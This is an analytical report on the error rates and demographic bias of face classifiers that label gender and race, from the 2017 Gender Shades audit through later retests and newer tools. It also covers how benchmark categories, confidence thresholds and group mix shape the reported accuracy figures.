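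They then trained the networks on UTKFace, which has more men than women and no separate Middle Eastern or Latino groups. Average accuracy for Black women fell from 75% to 61%, and Krishnan and colleagues took this as evidence that skewed training data makes the inequality worse. But accuracy for White women fell about as much, from 85% to 70%. The UTKFace training set was also only about an eighth the size of the FairFace one, which could explain part of the drop. The gap between women and men did grow after training on mostly male photos. But the experiment provides little evidence about the gap between Black and White women, because the two groups were about equally common in UTKFace and White women only modestly outnumbered Black women in FairFace.

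Krishnan and colleagues suggested face shape as another cause. They marked 68 points on each of several thousand faces and had an algorithm sort the faces into two clusters. When they gave it only the faces of Black women and men, most of the women and most of the men ended up in the same cluster. They took this as a sign that the two groups are hard to tell apart. This is weak evidence, because they didn't report the same exercise for women and men of any other race.

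A more recent result suggests that the gap isn't inevitable. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three openly available classifiers on computer-generated faces. On neutral portraits of Black women, InsightFace and DeepFace were right between 33% and 59% of the time, depending on the classifier and the image generator. The FairFace classifier was right for at least 95.5% of women in every racial group. Its balanced training photos may be the reason, although Krishnan and colleagues' networks were trained on the same photos and did worse on Black women in real photos. Generated faces may be easier to classify if the generator gives women more stereotypically feminine features.

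The experiments agree most on skin colour, which has at most a small effect when changed alone. Hair length explains some of the gap in the parliamentary photos. Face shape, make-up and training data probably explain much of the rest, but nobody has established how much each contributes. An error rate measured on darker-skinned women in one sample may therefore not hold in another where women wear their hair longer or use more make-up.

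### How far the audit's error rates apply

The portraits were easy to classify because people faced the camera in decent light. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on more varied photos, and Twitter profile pictures are more varied. But politicians are adults in formal dress, and an ordinary user may choose a picture that makes her gender more obvious. The audit can't show which effect is larger.

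It also covers a narrow range of people, with no parliaments from Asia or the Americas. About 97% of the darker-skinned politicians sat in African parliaments and 87% of the lighter-skinned ones in Nordic parliaments, so the skin-tone comparison is largely between Africans and northern Europeans. Buolamwini's thesis counted 15 darker-skinned women in the European parliaments, and Microsoft and Face++ made no errors on them. Fifteen women are too few for a reliable rate, but the result is a reason not to apply the one-in-three figure to darker-skinned women everywhere.

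The reference labels are also limited because annotators assigned every politician to one of two genders without asking the politicians themselves. The audit didn't test Face++'s race labels.

The error rates also seem to exclude undetected faces. In the thesis, Face++'s error rate for the 64 Senegalese women is 39.34%, which corresponds to 24 errors among 61 women, so the service probably failed to detect the other three.

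The figures describe the services in spring 2017. According to Gbekevi's *Analyzing the Impact of Gender Misclassification on Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), all three companies had reduced their errors on darker-skinned women by a 2018 retest. For studies that used Face++ before the audit, such as An and Weber's, the 2017 rates are closer in time than the retest rates, though the company may have changed its software between those studies and the audit.

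## How error rates changed with later versions and newer tools

An audit measures one version of a product on one kind of photo. Companies can update their online services at any time, often under the same product name, so two studies that both used Face++ may have relied on classifiers with very different error rates. To find the right error rate for a study, a researcher needs the date the photos were sent to the service, because the publication date can be misleading. For example, Messias and colleagues collected their pictures in December 2016, so anyone who reuses their labels today is relying on the output of software from that time.

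An update partway through a study can also distort its results. If a team labels some photos before the update and the rest after it, the share of women may appear to rise only because the newer version misclassifies fewer women as men.

### The August 2018 retest

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the parliamentary test on 21 August 2018. They sent the same portraits to Microsoft, Face++ and IBM, and added two companies that the first audit had not covered: Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition firm. The table gives the share of darker-skinned women whom each service labelled male, and the gap in percentage points between its worst and best results for the four groups:

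| Service | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 | 16.7 | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 22.5 | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 31.4 | 8.7% |

All five services still did worst on darker-skinned women and best on lighter-skinned men, but the error rate for darker-skinned women now depended heavily on the company. Someone who labelled photos of darker-skinned women like those in the benchmark that August should expect about 4% to have been mislabelled if they used Face++, and 31% if they used Amazon's Rekognition.

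The difference between Microsoft and Face++ is less certain. The benchmark has about 270 darker-skinned women, so the true error rate for this group could plausibly be between 0.4% and 4% for Microsoft and between 2% and 7% for Face++.

Like the first audit, the retest excluded faces that a service failed to detect. For Microsoft, these undetected faces may matter more than the remaining gender errors. Its error rate for darker-skinned women was 1.52%, which does not match any whole number of errors among 271 women but does match four errors among 263 or 264. Microsoft's service therefore probably failed to detect seven or eight of these women, about twice as many as it mislabelled.

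The remaining errors can still add up in a large sample. Buolamwini (2019) told a committee of the US Congress in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* that even a gap of a few percentage points affects many people when software processes millions of faces. At its 2018 error rates, Face++ would mislabel about 4,100 of every 100,000 darker-skinned women, compared with about 500 of every 100,000 lighter-skinned men.

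The update dates help match older studies with the right error rates. The auditors sent the three companies their results on 19 December 2017. IBM released a new version 66 days later, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190, in late June 2018. For Face++ labels from the months after its update, the retest is therefore a better guide than the original audit. The retest is still a poor guide to labels from 2022, because Face++ could have changed its software again by then.

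Raji and Buolamwini argue that publicly naming the companies pushed them to improve, and cite the worse results of Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. The comparison is suggestive, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017. They may also have been improving, from a worse starting point.

### The dispute over confidence thresholds

Amazon rejected the findings in January 2019. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, general manager Matt Wood objected that the auditors had tested gender classification but drawn conclusions about face recognition. He also said they had used a version of Rekognition that Amazon replaced in November 2018 and had not stated a confidence threshold.

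The first objection concerns police use. VentureBeat reported that about two dozen AI researchers answered it in an open letter, arguing that the two technologies are closely related and that bias in one is a cause for concern in the other. Social scientists can set this argument aside because they use the gender label itself.

Wood's point about versions is fair, and Amazon had its own test to support it. The company ran the new version on more than 12,000 photos, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. That sample was large enough to easily detect an error rate of 31% for African American women if the rates for other women were low. But Amazon published neither the photos nor the error rates, so nobody outside the company could check how hard the test was. Wood also mentioned a test that produced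 no false matches, but that test was about recognising individuals and provides no evidence about gender labels.

A service may return "female" with a confidence score of 99 for one face and 55 for another. A customer can set a threshold, such as 99, and ignore every label that scores below it. The retest had no threshold and counted whichever gender the service rated more likely. ITIF, a Washington think tank, argued in its *Note to Press* that this overstates the problem because it treats a guess and a near-certainty alike. ITIF quoted Amazon's documentation, which recommended a threshold of at least 99% wherever a wrong label could harm the people in the pictures.

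According to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini replied that software can be confident and wrong, that people often keep the default settings, and that some customers still use old versions after an update. A sheriff's office in Washington County had just told reporters that it set no threshold when using Rekognition for face recognition. Amazon also recommended a 99% threshold for that use, so at least one customer in a sensitive field was not following the advice.

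IBM rebuilt the parliamentary test for its new classifier and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. The main reason for the difference is that IBM counted only labels with a confidence above 99%. Muthukumar and colleagues at IBM Research got 17.5% with the August 2018 version and their own copy of the benchmark, which suggests that Raji and Buolamwini's figure was right for a user who keeps every label.

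Where did the other errors go? Suppose that both tests used the same classifier and the same 271 women, and that the threshold removed only wrong labels, which is the best possible case:

> women labelled correctly without a threshold: 271 − 46 = 225
>
> wrong labels that can remain at an error rate of 3.46%: 225 × 0.0346 ÷ 0.9654 = 8
>
> wrong labels that the threshold must have removed: 46 − 8 = 38

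At least 38 of the 271 women, or 14%, would then have no label. A real threshold also removes some correct labels. If it removed 50 correct labels, about a third of the women would have no label.

A threshold lowers the error rate among the labels that remain, but it can't increase the number of women whom the software labels correctly. IBM's classifier labeled at most 225 of these women correctly, with or without a threshold. A threshold works well for recruiting women for interviews, because a wrong label wastes an invitation while a missing label does little harm. It works less well for estimating what share of a platform's users are women. If the software gives lower confidence scores to darker-skinned women than to everyone else, the threshold removes a larger share of them, and the sample underrepresents them just as it would if face detection failed more often for them.

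Both sides were therefore partly right, since the relevant error rate depends on whether a study applied a confidence threshold. A researcher who kept every label needs the error rate without a threshold. One who applied a threshold needs the error rate among the remaining labels and the share of each group that the threshold removed. In 2017 only IBM's customers could apply one, because Microsoft and Face++ returned no confidence score with the gender label. Researchers can also use confidence scores in probability-based estimates if someone has checked how well the scores match the real error rates.

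### Whether companies fitted their software to the benchmark

An improvement on 1,270 portraits of politicians may not carry over to other pictures. A company that knows the test can tune its software to those faces without making it much more accurate on others. Raji and Buolamwini raised this possibility. They had not given the benchmark to any company before the retest, but the portraits came from public websites and the first audit described how to collect them. IBM's replication shows that a company could rebuild the set.

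In MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, Ruchir Puri, then chief architect of IBM's Watson, said that IBM had trained a new model on half a million images with a more balanced mix of people and had checked it against Buolamwini's benchmark. The work had taken eight or nine months by February 2018, so it began well before the auditors sent IBM their results, and Puri said that the model was not specifically a response to the paper. IBM also had the worst 2018 result of the three companies, with 17% of the darker-skinned women mislabelled, so its engineers are unlikely to have been tuning the software to these particular faces.

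Microsoft said it had expanded its training data, collected new photos with a focus on skin tone, gender and age, and revised its test data. It reported that error rates for people with darker skin had fallen by a factor of up to 20, but did not give the rates. On the auditors' portraits of politicians, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell by a factor of about 14. The rough agreement between these figures suggests that the improvement was not limited to those portraits, though Microsoft chose its own test data.

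In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024) collected photos of 6,579 professional cricketers from eight countries and used them to test Amazon, Microsoft and Face++, along with two open-source tools. They treated Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa as the Global North, and India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies as the Global South. For Face++, the gap in accuracy between men and women was at most 10 percentage points in the northern countries but reached 38.5 in the southern ones.

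This result is much worse than expected from the 2018 retest, and gives reason to doubt that the improvement in Face++ extended to all darker-skinned women. But it isn't a reliable error rate for ordinary portraits, because the 38.5 points is the largest gap in a test that also used noisy, blurred, black-and-white and masked copies of the photos. Jaiswal and colleagues had also cropped the pictures to the face, which can remove hair that helps a classifier recognise a woman. The players came mostly from South Asia, which the parliamentary benchmark did not cover. Face++ could therefore have improved on African faces and still do badly on South Asian ones, even if nobody had fitted it to the benchmark.

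For Microsoft and IBM, then, the evidence points to real improvement. For Face++, which social scientists have used far more, the question remains open.

### Which services still return gender or race

Two of the three companies in the first audit no longer offer a gender label. IBM left the face recognition market in June 2020 and shut down its service. Microsoft announced that it would retire gender classification in 2023. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, quotes Microsoft in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* as choosing not to support a general-purpose system that "purports to infer" gender, age or emotional states.

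Amazon Rekognition and Face++ still returned gender in 2026. Neither lists race as an output, so a researcher who wants race labels from photos has to use an open classifier, such as DeepFace or FairFace, or ask a general-purpose AI model.

These withdrawals make older studies harder to check. Nobody can now test IBM's classifier, or the race labels that Face++ returned to An and Weber, on photos of people whose gender or race is already known. The only remaining way to measure the errors directly is to compare labels assigned at the time with how the people pictured describe themselves. The League has released the services' original responses from the first audit, so others can recalculate the 2017 error rates. But it no longer distributes the portraits, because European data protection law now covers many of them. Anyone who wants to test a newer tool on the same politicians must rebuild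 the set.

In the European Union, researchers who infer race with a commercial tool also run a real legal risk under the AI Act. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned the use of systems that categorise individual people from biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their race. Inferring only gender probably avoids the ban, because gender isn't on the list of banned inferences, although the Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems may still apply. The Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which could cover a classifier that academics built for their own studies but is unlikely to cover a commercial service. Article 5 also allows the labelling of lawfully acquired sets of images, and a team working on stored profile pictures might invoke that exception. However, the Act's preamble illustrates it with sorting images by hair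 or eye colour, and attaching a race to each user's account seems much closer to what the ban describes. Publishing only group totals may not help, since the software still has to assign a race to each person first.

### Error rates of current tools

Amazon's gender labels seem to have improved since the 2018 retest, but their accuracy still varies between groups. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) compared Rekognition with two open classifiers, InsightFace and DeepFace, on faces grouped by ethnicity and by how attractive they looked. Rekognition did best overall, scoring 100% for women classed as attractive and 89% for women classed as unattractive. The study calls this score "positive predictive value", the term that Buolamwini and Gebru misapplied to recall. The largest drop this time was for Asian women classed as unattractive, not for Black women.

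If profile pictures follow the same pattern, a sample labelled by Rekognition would lose some women because of their looks, even within one ethnic group, and an audit that compared only skin tones would not detect the loss.

One clear advantage of open classifiers over online services is that a researcher can download a particular version and run it again years later, so an error rate measured on that version remains valid for similar photos. Open classifiers differ greatly in quality, though. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three of them on 1,832 computer-generated faces: FairFace, DeepFace and CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a written description.

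| Classifier | Gender correct | Race correct |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace and CLIP | over 99% | 95% to 96% |
| DeepFace | 93% | 88% |

These figures are averages over eight combinations of race and gender, so DeepFace could score 93% overall and still do very poorly on one of them. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, DeepFace and InsightFace labelled only 33% to 59% of Black women correctly. If DeepFace's accuracy for Black women were in that range, Black women were an eighth of the faces, and it made no mistakes on anyone else, its overall accuracy would still be between 92% and 95%.

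The test was also easier than labelling real people. The researchers checked each label against the race and gender they had asked the image generator to draw, and a generator asked for a "Black woman" may draw an unusually typical face. Both generators use a version of CLIP to interpret prompts, which could make the pictures especially easy for CLIP to label. The researchers also left out the Middle Eastern and Latino categories because classifiers often confuse them with others. A study of Latino users would need the Latino category, so the 95% for race is weak evidence of how well FairFace would work in one. FairFace's gender result is more convincing because it matches the one in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*. But both tests used computer-generated faces, and FairFace may do worse on Black women in real photos, as Krishnan and colleagues' networks did.

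The newest tools are vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in words. Yang, Yao and colleagues reported high accuracy for OpenAI's model on X profiles, but that figure is also an average, so the model could still have a problem like Gemini's tendency to label White faces Hispanic.

Some open models do far worse. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) tested six diffusion models, a new type that starts with a blank answer and fills in words at any position over several rounds. Most language models instead write an answer one word at a time from left to right. The six models were given photos from the FairFace collection, with two different amounts of background around the face, and asked about gender and race. Accuracy fell to almost zero for underrepresented racial groups. The models also misclassified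 one gender more often than the other, and which gender depended on the model family.

These results show that a model can be competitive on other visual tasks, as several of these six were, and still be useless for labelling some groups. When accuracy for a group is near zero, the group almost disappears from the labelled sample because its members are put in other categories. Since some models made opposite gender errors, two teams could label the same photos with different models and disagree about whether men or women are in the majority. The results don't provide an error rate for OpenAI's or Google's models.

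## What gender and race labels from a face can mean

An error rate depends on what the tester counts as the right answer, and for race and gender there may be more than one. For example, a woman with a Black mother and a White father might tick both "Black" and "White" on a census form. Most strangers who see her profile picture might take her for Hispanic, and her skin in that picture might be medium brown. If a classifier labels her Black, whether that's a mistake depends on whether the researcher wanted to know her identity, how other people see her, or her skin tone.

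### Which question needs which label

| Research question | What the label should record |
|---|---|
| Is the share of Black people on Twitter the same as in the population? | The race users would report themselves |
| Do passengers avoid drivers who look African? | The race passengers see |
| Does face detection fail more often on dark skin? | Skin tone in the photo |

The first question needs self-reported race because the census asks people to choose their own categories. The second needs perceived race. Passengers on BlaBlaCar react to a driver's name and photo, so if they take him to be African, "African" is the right label for Lambin and Palikot's study of discrimination, even if he would describe himself differently.

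Perceived race also depends on the observer. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, point out that someone considered Black in the United States may not be considered Black in Brazil. Ideally, then, a study of French passengers would check its labels against the judgement of French people.

Tests of Face++ have used different kinds of reference label, so their results aren't directly comparable. An and Weber relied on users' own words, and Buolamwini and Gebru mainly on annotators. Chakraborty and colleagues at MPI-SWS, a German computer science institute, asked three volunteers to label 100 profile pictures. The volunteers agreed completely on gender and nearly as well on race (0.865 on a version of kappa for more than two people). The 79% accuracy reported for Face++ on race is therefore how often it matched the label most volunteers chose. It could match the users' own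 answers less often, since three people can agree that the woman in the example is Hispanic and all be wrong about her identity.

### Face++'s three racial categories

Face++ labelled race as White, Black or Asian, with no option for "other" or "mixed". In the census figures that Chakraborty and colleagues used, these three groups add up to 89.8% of the US population. Face++ could not correctly label the other 10.2%, who include Native Americans, Pacific Islanders and people who reported more than one race. If Twitter had the same mix of people, Face++ would have mislabelled about one user in ten even if it made no other errors.

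The census behind these figures recorded Hispanic origin separately from race, so a Hispanic person could also be counted as White, Black or Asian. Many Hispanic people chose "some other race" instead, and they make up much of the 10.2%. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, usually treats Hispanic as a separate category and counts only non-Hispanic people as White. A researcher who compares Face++'s White users with Pew's is therefore comparing two different groups. Chakraborty and colleagues listed the missing Hispanic category as a limitation of their study. The gap is large, since *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, a Pew survey, found that 17% of adult Twitter users in the US were Hispanic (Wojcik and Hughes, 2019).

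Other companies use different racial categories. SkyBiometry offers White, Black, Asian, Indian and Hispanic. Baidu, the Chinese search company, lists "yellow, white, black, and arabs". Baidu has a category for an Egyptian user, but the software in Lambin and Palikot's study would probably have labeled him White. Two teams could find different racial groups among the same accounts simply because they chose different vendors.

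### Did Asians make up 18% of American Twitter users?

Chakraborty and colleagues used Face++ on what seems to be the same 2016 sample of 1.7 million American users that Messias and colleagues studied. They compared the results with the census:

| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| US population (census) | 72.4% | 12.6% | 4.8% |
| Twitter users (Face++) | 67.9% | 13.7% | 18.3% |

They treated the last column as accurate and wrote that Asians were about four times as common on Twitter as in the population. Survey data make this very hard to believe. In late 2018, 22% of American adults used Twitter, according to Wojcik and Hughes. If Asian adults had been 3.8 times as common on Twitter as in the population (18.3 ÷ 4.8), about 84% of them would have had to use it.

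Asian Americans seem to use X more than average. In a 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, 27% of Asian adults used X, compared with 18% of all adults. At one and a half times the average rate, a group that makes up 4.8% of the population would be about 7% of users. In a different survey, Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025), Asians were also 7% of the people who regularly got news on X.

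Both surveys came about a decade after the Face++ data, and the platform's users may have changed. A survey by Wojcik and Hughes, closer in time to that data, found that 60% of adult users were White, 11% Black and 17% Hispanic, which leaves about 12% for Asians and everyone else combined. That 12% is best read as an upper limit on the Asian share, though the survey was in English and would have missed some Asian users. It also covered only adults, while Face++ classified 29% of users as between 13 and 19.

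Some of the excess could exist because Asian users were more likely than everyone else to get a label. But that alone would turn a true share of 7% into 18.3% only if they were nearly three times as likely. Most of the excess is more likely to be people of other races who were mislabeled as Asian.

Some of them may have been people for whom Face++ had no category. If it had labelled all of the 10.2% as Asian, the Asian share would have risen from 4.8% to 15%, and higher Twitter use among Asians would have raised it to about 17%. This assumption is extreme, so Face++ probably also mislabelled some White and Black users.

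The gender labels also look odd. About 61% of the users whom Face++ labelled Asian were also labelled female, compared with 52% of those it labelled White or Black. The published totals fit three possible explanations: Face++ was especially likely to label non-Asian women Asian, it was especially likely to label Asian men female, or Asian women were more likely than Asian men to post a portrait.

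### How consistently face datasets define race

Developers train race classifiers on photos that annotators have sorted into categories. Khan and Fu tested whether different teams of annotators mean the same thing by the same category. They used four photo collections (FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW) that all include White, Black, Asian and South Asian faces. They trained one classifier on each collection, so that it would learn that team's labelling habits, and then ran all four on the same faces.

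The classifier trained on BFW gave the expected label to 90% of new photos from BFW but to only 72% of photos from the other three collections. The corresponding drop was 12 percentage points for the classifier trained on RFW and between four and five points for the classifiers trained on the other two collections.

This could happen because annotators apply different rules, or because a classifier is given faces unlike those it was trained on. To find out, Khan and Fu split each collection into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. The three classifiers from each collection had less training data but usually agreed with each other more than the four original ones did, which Khan and Fu took as evidence of conflicting rules. The difference was small, though. Average kappa scores were 0.60 to 0.78 for the thirds and 0.55 to 0.73 for the originals. Thirds of one collection also contain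 similar kinds of photos, so conflicting rules may not fully explain the difference.

Agreement varied by category. It was highest for faces labelled Black (0.78), followed by Asian (0.73), South Asian (0.645) and White (0.615). To see who falls outside the typical image of each category, Khan and Fu collected photos of two ethnic groups from each region and measured how well the four classifiers agreed about them:

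| Region | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean: 0.96 | Filipino: 0.47 |
| Africa | Gambian: 0.89 | Ethiopian: 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic: 0.94 | Sardinian: 0.49 |
| South Asia | Bengali: 0.70 | Balochi: 0.35 |

The exact scores are uncertain because each group has only 27 to 49 photos, but most of the gaps are large. The gaps also cast doubt on the high score for Black faces. Khan and Fu suspect that the collections contain a narrow range of Black people, mostly of West or Central African descent, so the classifiers agree about those faces but disagree about Ethiopian ones.

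The US census counts both Koreans and Filipinos as Asian. If a commercial classifier followed the pattern Khan and Fu found, a sample of "Asian" Twitter users would include most of the Koreans but miss many of the Filipinos, and a finding about Asian users would mainly describe East Asians. Khan and Fu didn't test Face++, so it is unclear how far this applies to studies that used it.

More photos of each user wouldn't necessarily help. Two of the collections have several pictures of each person, and the classifiers disagreed about some people in picture after picture. Averaging the labels can correct for one badly lit photo, but it can't determine the race of someone the categories don't fit.

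### Transgender and non-binary people

Gender services have a similar problem, because they offer only two categories. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, collected 2,450 Instagram photos whose owners had tagged them with one of seven gender hashtags, 350 photos for each. They kept only clear, unfiltered pictures of a single face and sent them to four services. The table shows how often each service returned the gender that matched the hashtag:

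| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| #nonbinary, #agender, #genderqueer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These three groups scored zero because every service could label a face only as male or female. Scheuerman and colleagues could therefore score them without checking any labels.

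The other rows are less certain as estimates for all transgender people. Someone who tags a photo #transman may look different from a trans man who doesn't, and the #man photos could include trans men too. The results also don't cover Face++, which Scheuerman and colleagues left out because its terms allowed the company to use customers' photos for research and product development.

Scheuerman and colleagues used each person's own description as the reference label, so their test doesn't show how often the services matched what strangers would see. In a study of how strangers treat users, "female" could be the right label for a trans man whom most people take for a woman. One service in the test, from the American company Clarifai, called its output "gender appearance" and used the values "masculine" and "feminine". These terms more accurately describe what software can infer from a photo,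 but Clarifai still had the lowest score for trans women.

These errors have little effect on a platform's overall gender balance if the groups are small. If 1% of users are non-binary, the software will mislabel all of them, but that 1% is smaller than the error rate for women and men in most tests. But a researcher studying harassment of non-binary users could not use this software to find them, and would count the harassment they received as harassment of women or men.

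### Why skin-tone audits don't give error rates for Black users

Buolamwini and Gebru found that Face++ had a 34.5% error rate on darker-skinned women, but that rate may not hold for Black women on Twitter. They defined the "darker" group by skin type, so it only partly overlaps with Black women. Many South Asian and Hispanic women have darker skin, and some Black women have lighter skin.

Suppose that a fifth of the Black women in a sample have skin that Buolamwini and Gebru would have classed as lighter, and that error rates depend only on skin type. The rate for Black women would then be:

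> 0.8 × 34.5% + 0.2 × 6.0% = 28.8%

Even this figure would probably be wrong, because error rates seem to depend more on hair and face shape than on skin colour. A Black American woman, a Senegalese politician and an Indian woman with equally dark skin differ in these features. An error rate for Black users has to come from a test on Black people like those in the study.

Skin tone is also hard to measure. Dermatologists designed the six-step Fitzpatrick scale to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, not how it looks in a photo. Many newer datasets use the Monk Skin Tone scale, which has ten tones and describes visible colour.

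Annotators still disagree when they use a finer scale. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had one expert rate 3,564 people on the Monk scale and two others rate 1,000 of them again. The annotators were told not to guess a person's tone from their race. On average, two annotators chose the same tone for 38.8% of people and were within one tone for 88%. The ratings are therefore good enough to separate very light from very dark skin, but they are less reliable near the middle, where a one-step difference can move someone from an audit's "lighter" group to its "darker" one.

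Lighting can cause much larger errors. According to Matias and colleagues, someone with the darkest tone on the scale can look like a 3 in very bright light. Measuring colour by computer doesn't solve this. A common measure is the individual typology angle (ITA), which uses the skin's lightness in the photo, L* (from 0 for black to 100 for white), and its position between blue and yellow, b*:

> ITA = arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*) × 180 ÷ π

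A higher angle means lighter skin. Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025), in *TrustSkin*, counted anything below 30° as dark and 30° to 55° as medium. A face with L* = 45 and b* = 18 has an angle of about −16°, which is clearly dark. If brighter light raises L* to 62 and leaves b* unchanged, the angle rises to about 34° and the same person counts as medium.

Cabanas and colleagues compared ITA with a measure that also uses hue. The two measures mostly gave the same results for light skin but often classified medium and dark faces differently, so an audit's choice of measure can change who counts as dark-skinned. Their alternative may not suit other photos without adjustment, because it depends on colour thresholds they set by hand.

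For some questions, the effect of lighting doesn't matter. If a researcher wants to know whether people reply less often to profile pictures with darker skin, the skin tone in the picture is what matters, because other users see only the picture. The person's actual skin tone would matter in a study of sunburn, for example.

### Whether researchers should assign these categories

The main argument for using perceived categories is that people discriminate on the basis of what they perceive. Topaz, Higdon and colleagues make this argument in *Race- and gender-based under-representation of creative contributors* (2022), a study of artists, fashion designers, film-makers and musicians. They accept that only the individual can say what their identity is. But a casting agent who thinks an actor is Black may treat the actor worse whether or not the agent is right. A survey asking famous people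 how they identify would probably get few replies, so without perceived categories, researchers would find it much harder to document this kind of exclusion.

The argument is sound, but it supports human judgements better than software labels. Topaz and colleagues had at least four people in the United States research each person, and gave more weight to confident answers. A classifier's label serves the same purpose only if it matches what the relevant people see. Face++'s 18.3% for Asians is also a poor measure of perceived race, unless strangers would have taken most of those users for Asian.

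Perceived race is also easily confused with racial identity. Topaz and colleagues found that people from racial and ethnic minorities made up 22% of the artists in their data, compared with 39% of the US population. The artist figure is based on how workers perceived the artists, while the population figure is based on how Americans describe themselves. If workers took some Hispanic or multiracial artists for White, the true gap is smaller, though the error would have to be very large to explain a 17-point difference.

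Critics object to sorting faces by gender and race at all. Khan and Fu argue that software makes a loose and changing social idea look like a fixed physical fact, and spreads the categories of the countries that build it. The people it labels usually haven't agreed to be labelled and can't correct the result. One Instagram user in Scheuerman and colleagues' study had written in capitals that nobody should call them a girl, but every service that returned a gender labelled them female. Microsoft said it restricted such features because of the risk of "stereotyping, discrimination, or unfair denial of services".

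Governments can also use the same technology to single out a minority. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* describes a confidential Huawei test report on face recognition software from Megvii, the company behind Face++. According to the report, the software passed tests of ethnicity detection and of a "Uyghur alert", which flags members of a Muslim minority in China. The report doesn't say where anyone used the system.

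A study that publishes only group averages is far less dangerous than a police alarm, and banning all perceived categories would mainly help people who discriminate avoid being found out. But the objections still matter for how researchers work. Anyone who sends a million profile pictures to a service with terms like those Scheuerman and colleagues found at Face++ may be helping the company improve its software. Running an open classifier on one's own computer avoids this, and deleting the individual labels after the analysis prevents anyone from using them to look up a person's supposed race.

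## How an overall accuracy figure conceals subgroup errors

Aggregate accuracy is an average over everyone in a test, so each group affects it in proportion to its size. A classifier can do very badly on a small group and still have a high score. The overall error rate, which is 100% minus the accuracy, is:

> (group A's share × group A's error rate) + (group B's share × group B's error rate) + the same product for every other group

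### One classifier, three samples

Chakraborty and colleagues calculated the share of their 1.7 million American Twitter users in each combination of race and gender. The table below pairs those shares with Face++'s error rates on politicians' portraits in the 2017 audit. The audit compared skin tones, not races, so for illustration the table treats Black users as darker-skinned and White and Asian users as lighter-skinned.

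| Group | Share of users | Error rate | Contribution to overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 7.13% | 34.5% | 2.46 points |
| Black men | 6.55% | 0.7% | 0.05 points |
| White and Asian women | 46.23% | 6.0% | 2.77 points |
| White and Asian men | 40.14% | 0.8% | 0.32 points |
| Everyone | 100% | | 5.60 points |

If Black women made up 7% of users, a researcher could truthfully report 94.4% accuracy for Face++ even if it misclassified the gender of a third of them. Black women would then account for 44% of the errors. If Face++ labelled every Black woman male, its overall accuracy would still be 89.7%.

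A group's error rate can't be higher than the overall error rate divided by the group's share. Here the overall error rate is 5.6% and Black women's share is 7.13%, so an accuracy of 94.4% is compatible with any error rate for them from zero to 79%. If accuracy were below about 93%, their error rate could be anything up to 100%.

The overall figure also changes with the mix of people, even when the classifier treats each group exactly as before. Lima, Reis and colleagues (2018), in *Inside the Right-Leaning Echo Chambers*, ran Face++ on 35,493 users of Gab, a barely moderated social network with many conservative members. Face++ labelled only 2.2% of them as Black women. With the same four error rates, the results for the three samples would be:

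| Sample | Black or darker-skinned women | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians in the 2017 audit | 21.3% | 90.8% |
| Twitter users | 7.1% | 94.4% |
| Gab users | 2.2% | 96.9% |

(For the politicians, Buolamwini and Gebru give an accuracy of 90.0%. The calculation reproduces their totals for Microsoft and IBM, so one of their Face++ figures is probably slightly off.)

Reporting accuracy separately for women and men helps, but it can still hide errors in smaller subgroups. In the Twitter example, Face++ would mislabel 9.8% of women and 0.8% of men. Split by race, it would mislabel 18.3% of Black users and 3.6% of everyone else. Neither split shows the 34.5% error rate for Black women. An and Weber reported recall separately for women and men, but their test couldn't show whether Black women fared worse than White women.

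The Twitter example is only a rough guide to what happened on the platform, because its group shares come from Face++ and so contain the software's own mistakes. The shares also differ slightly between publications. Messias and colleagues, who used the same set of users, counted more Black men (7.8%) than Black women (6.5%), while Chakraborty and colleagues counted more Black women. Using Messias and colleagues' shares would lower the overall error rate only slightly, from 5.6% to 5.4%.

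### The checks that researchers relied on

Chakraborty and colleagues checked Face++ on 100 random profile pictures. It matched the volunteers' majority label for gender on 88% of the pictures and for race on 79%. With so few pictures, the true figures could plausibly be from 80% to 93% for gender and from 70% to 86% for race.

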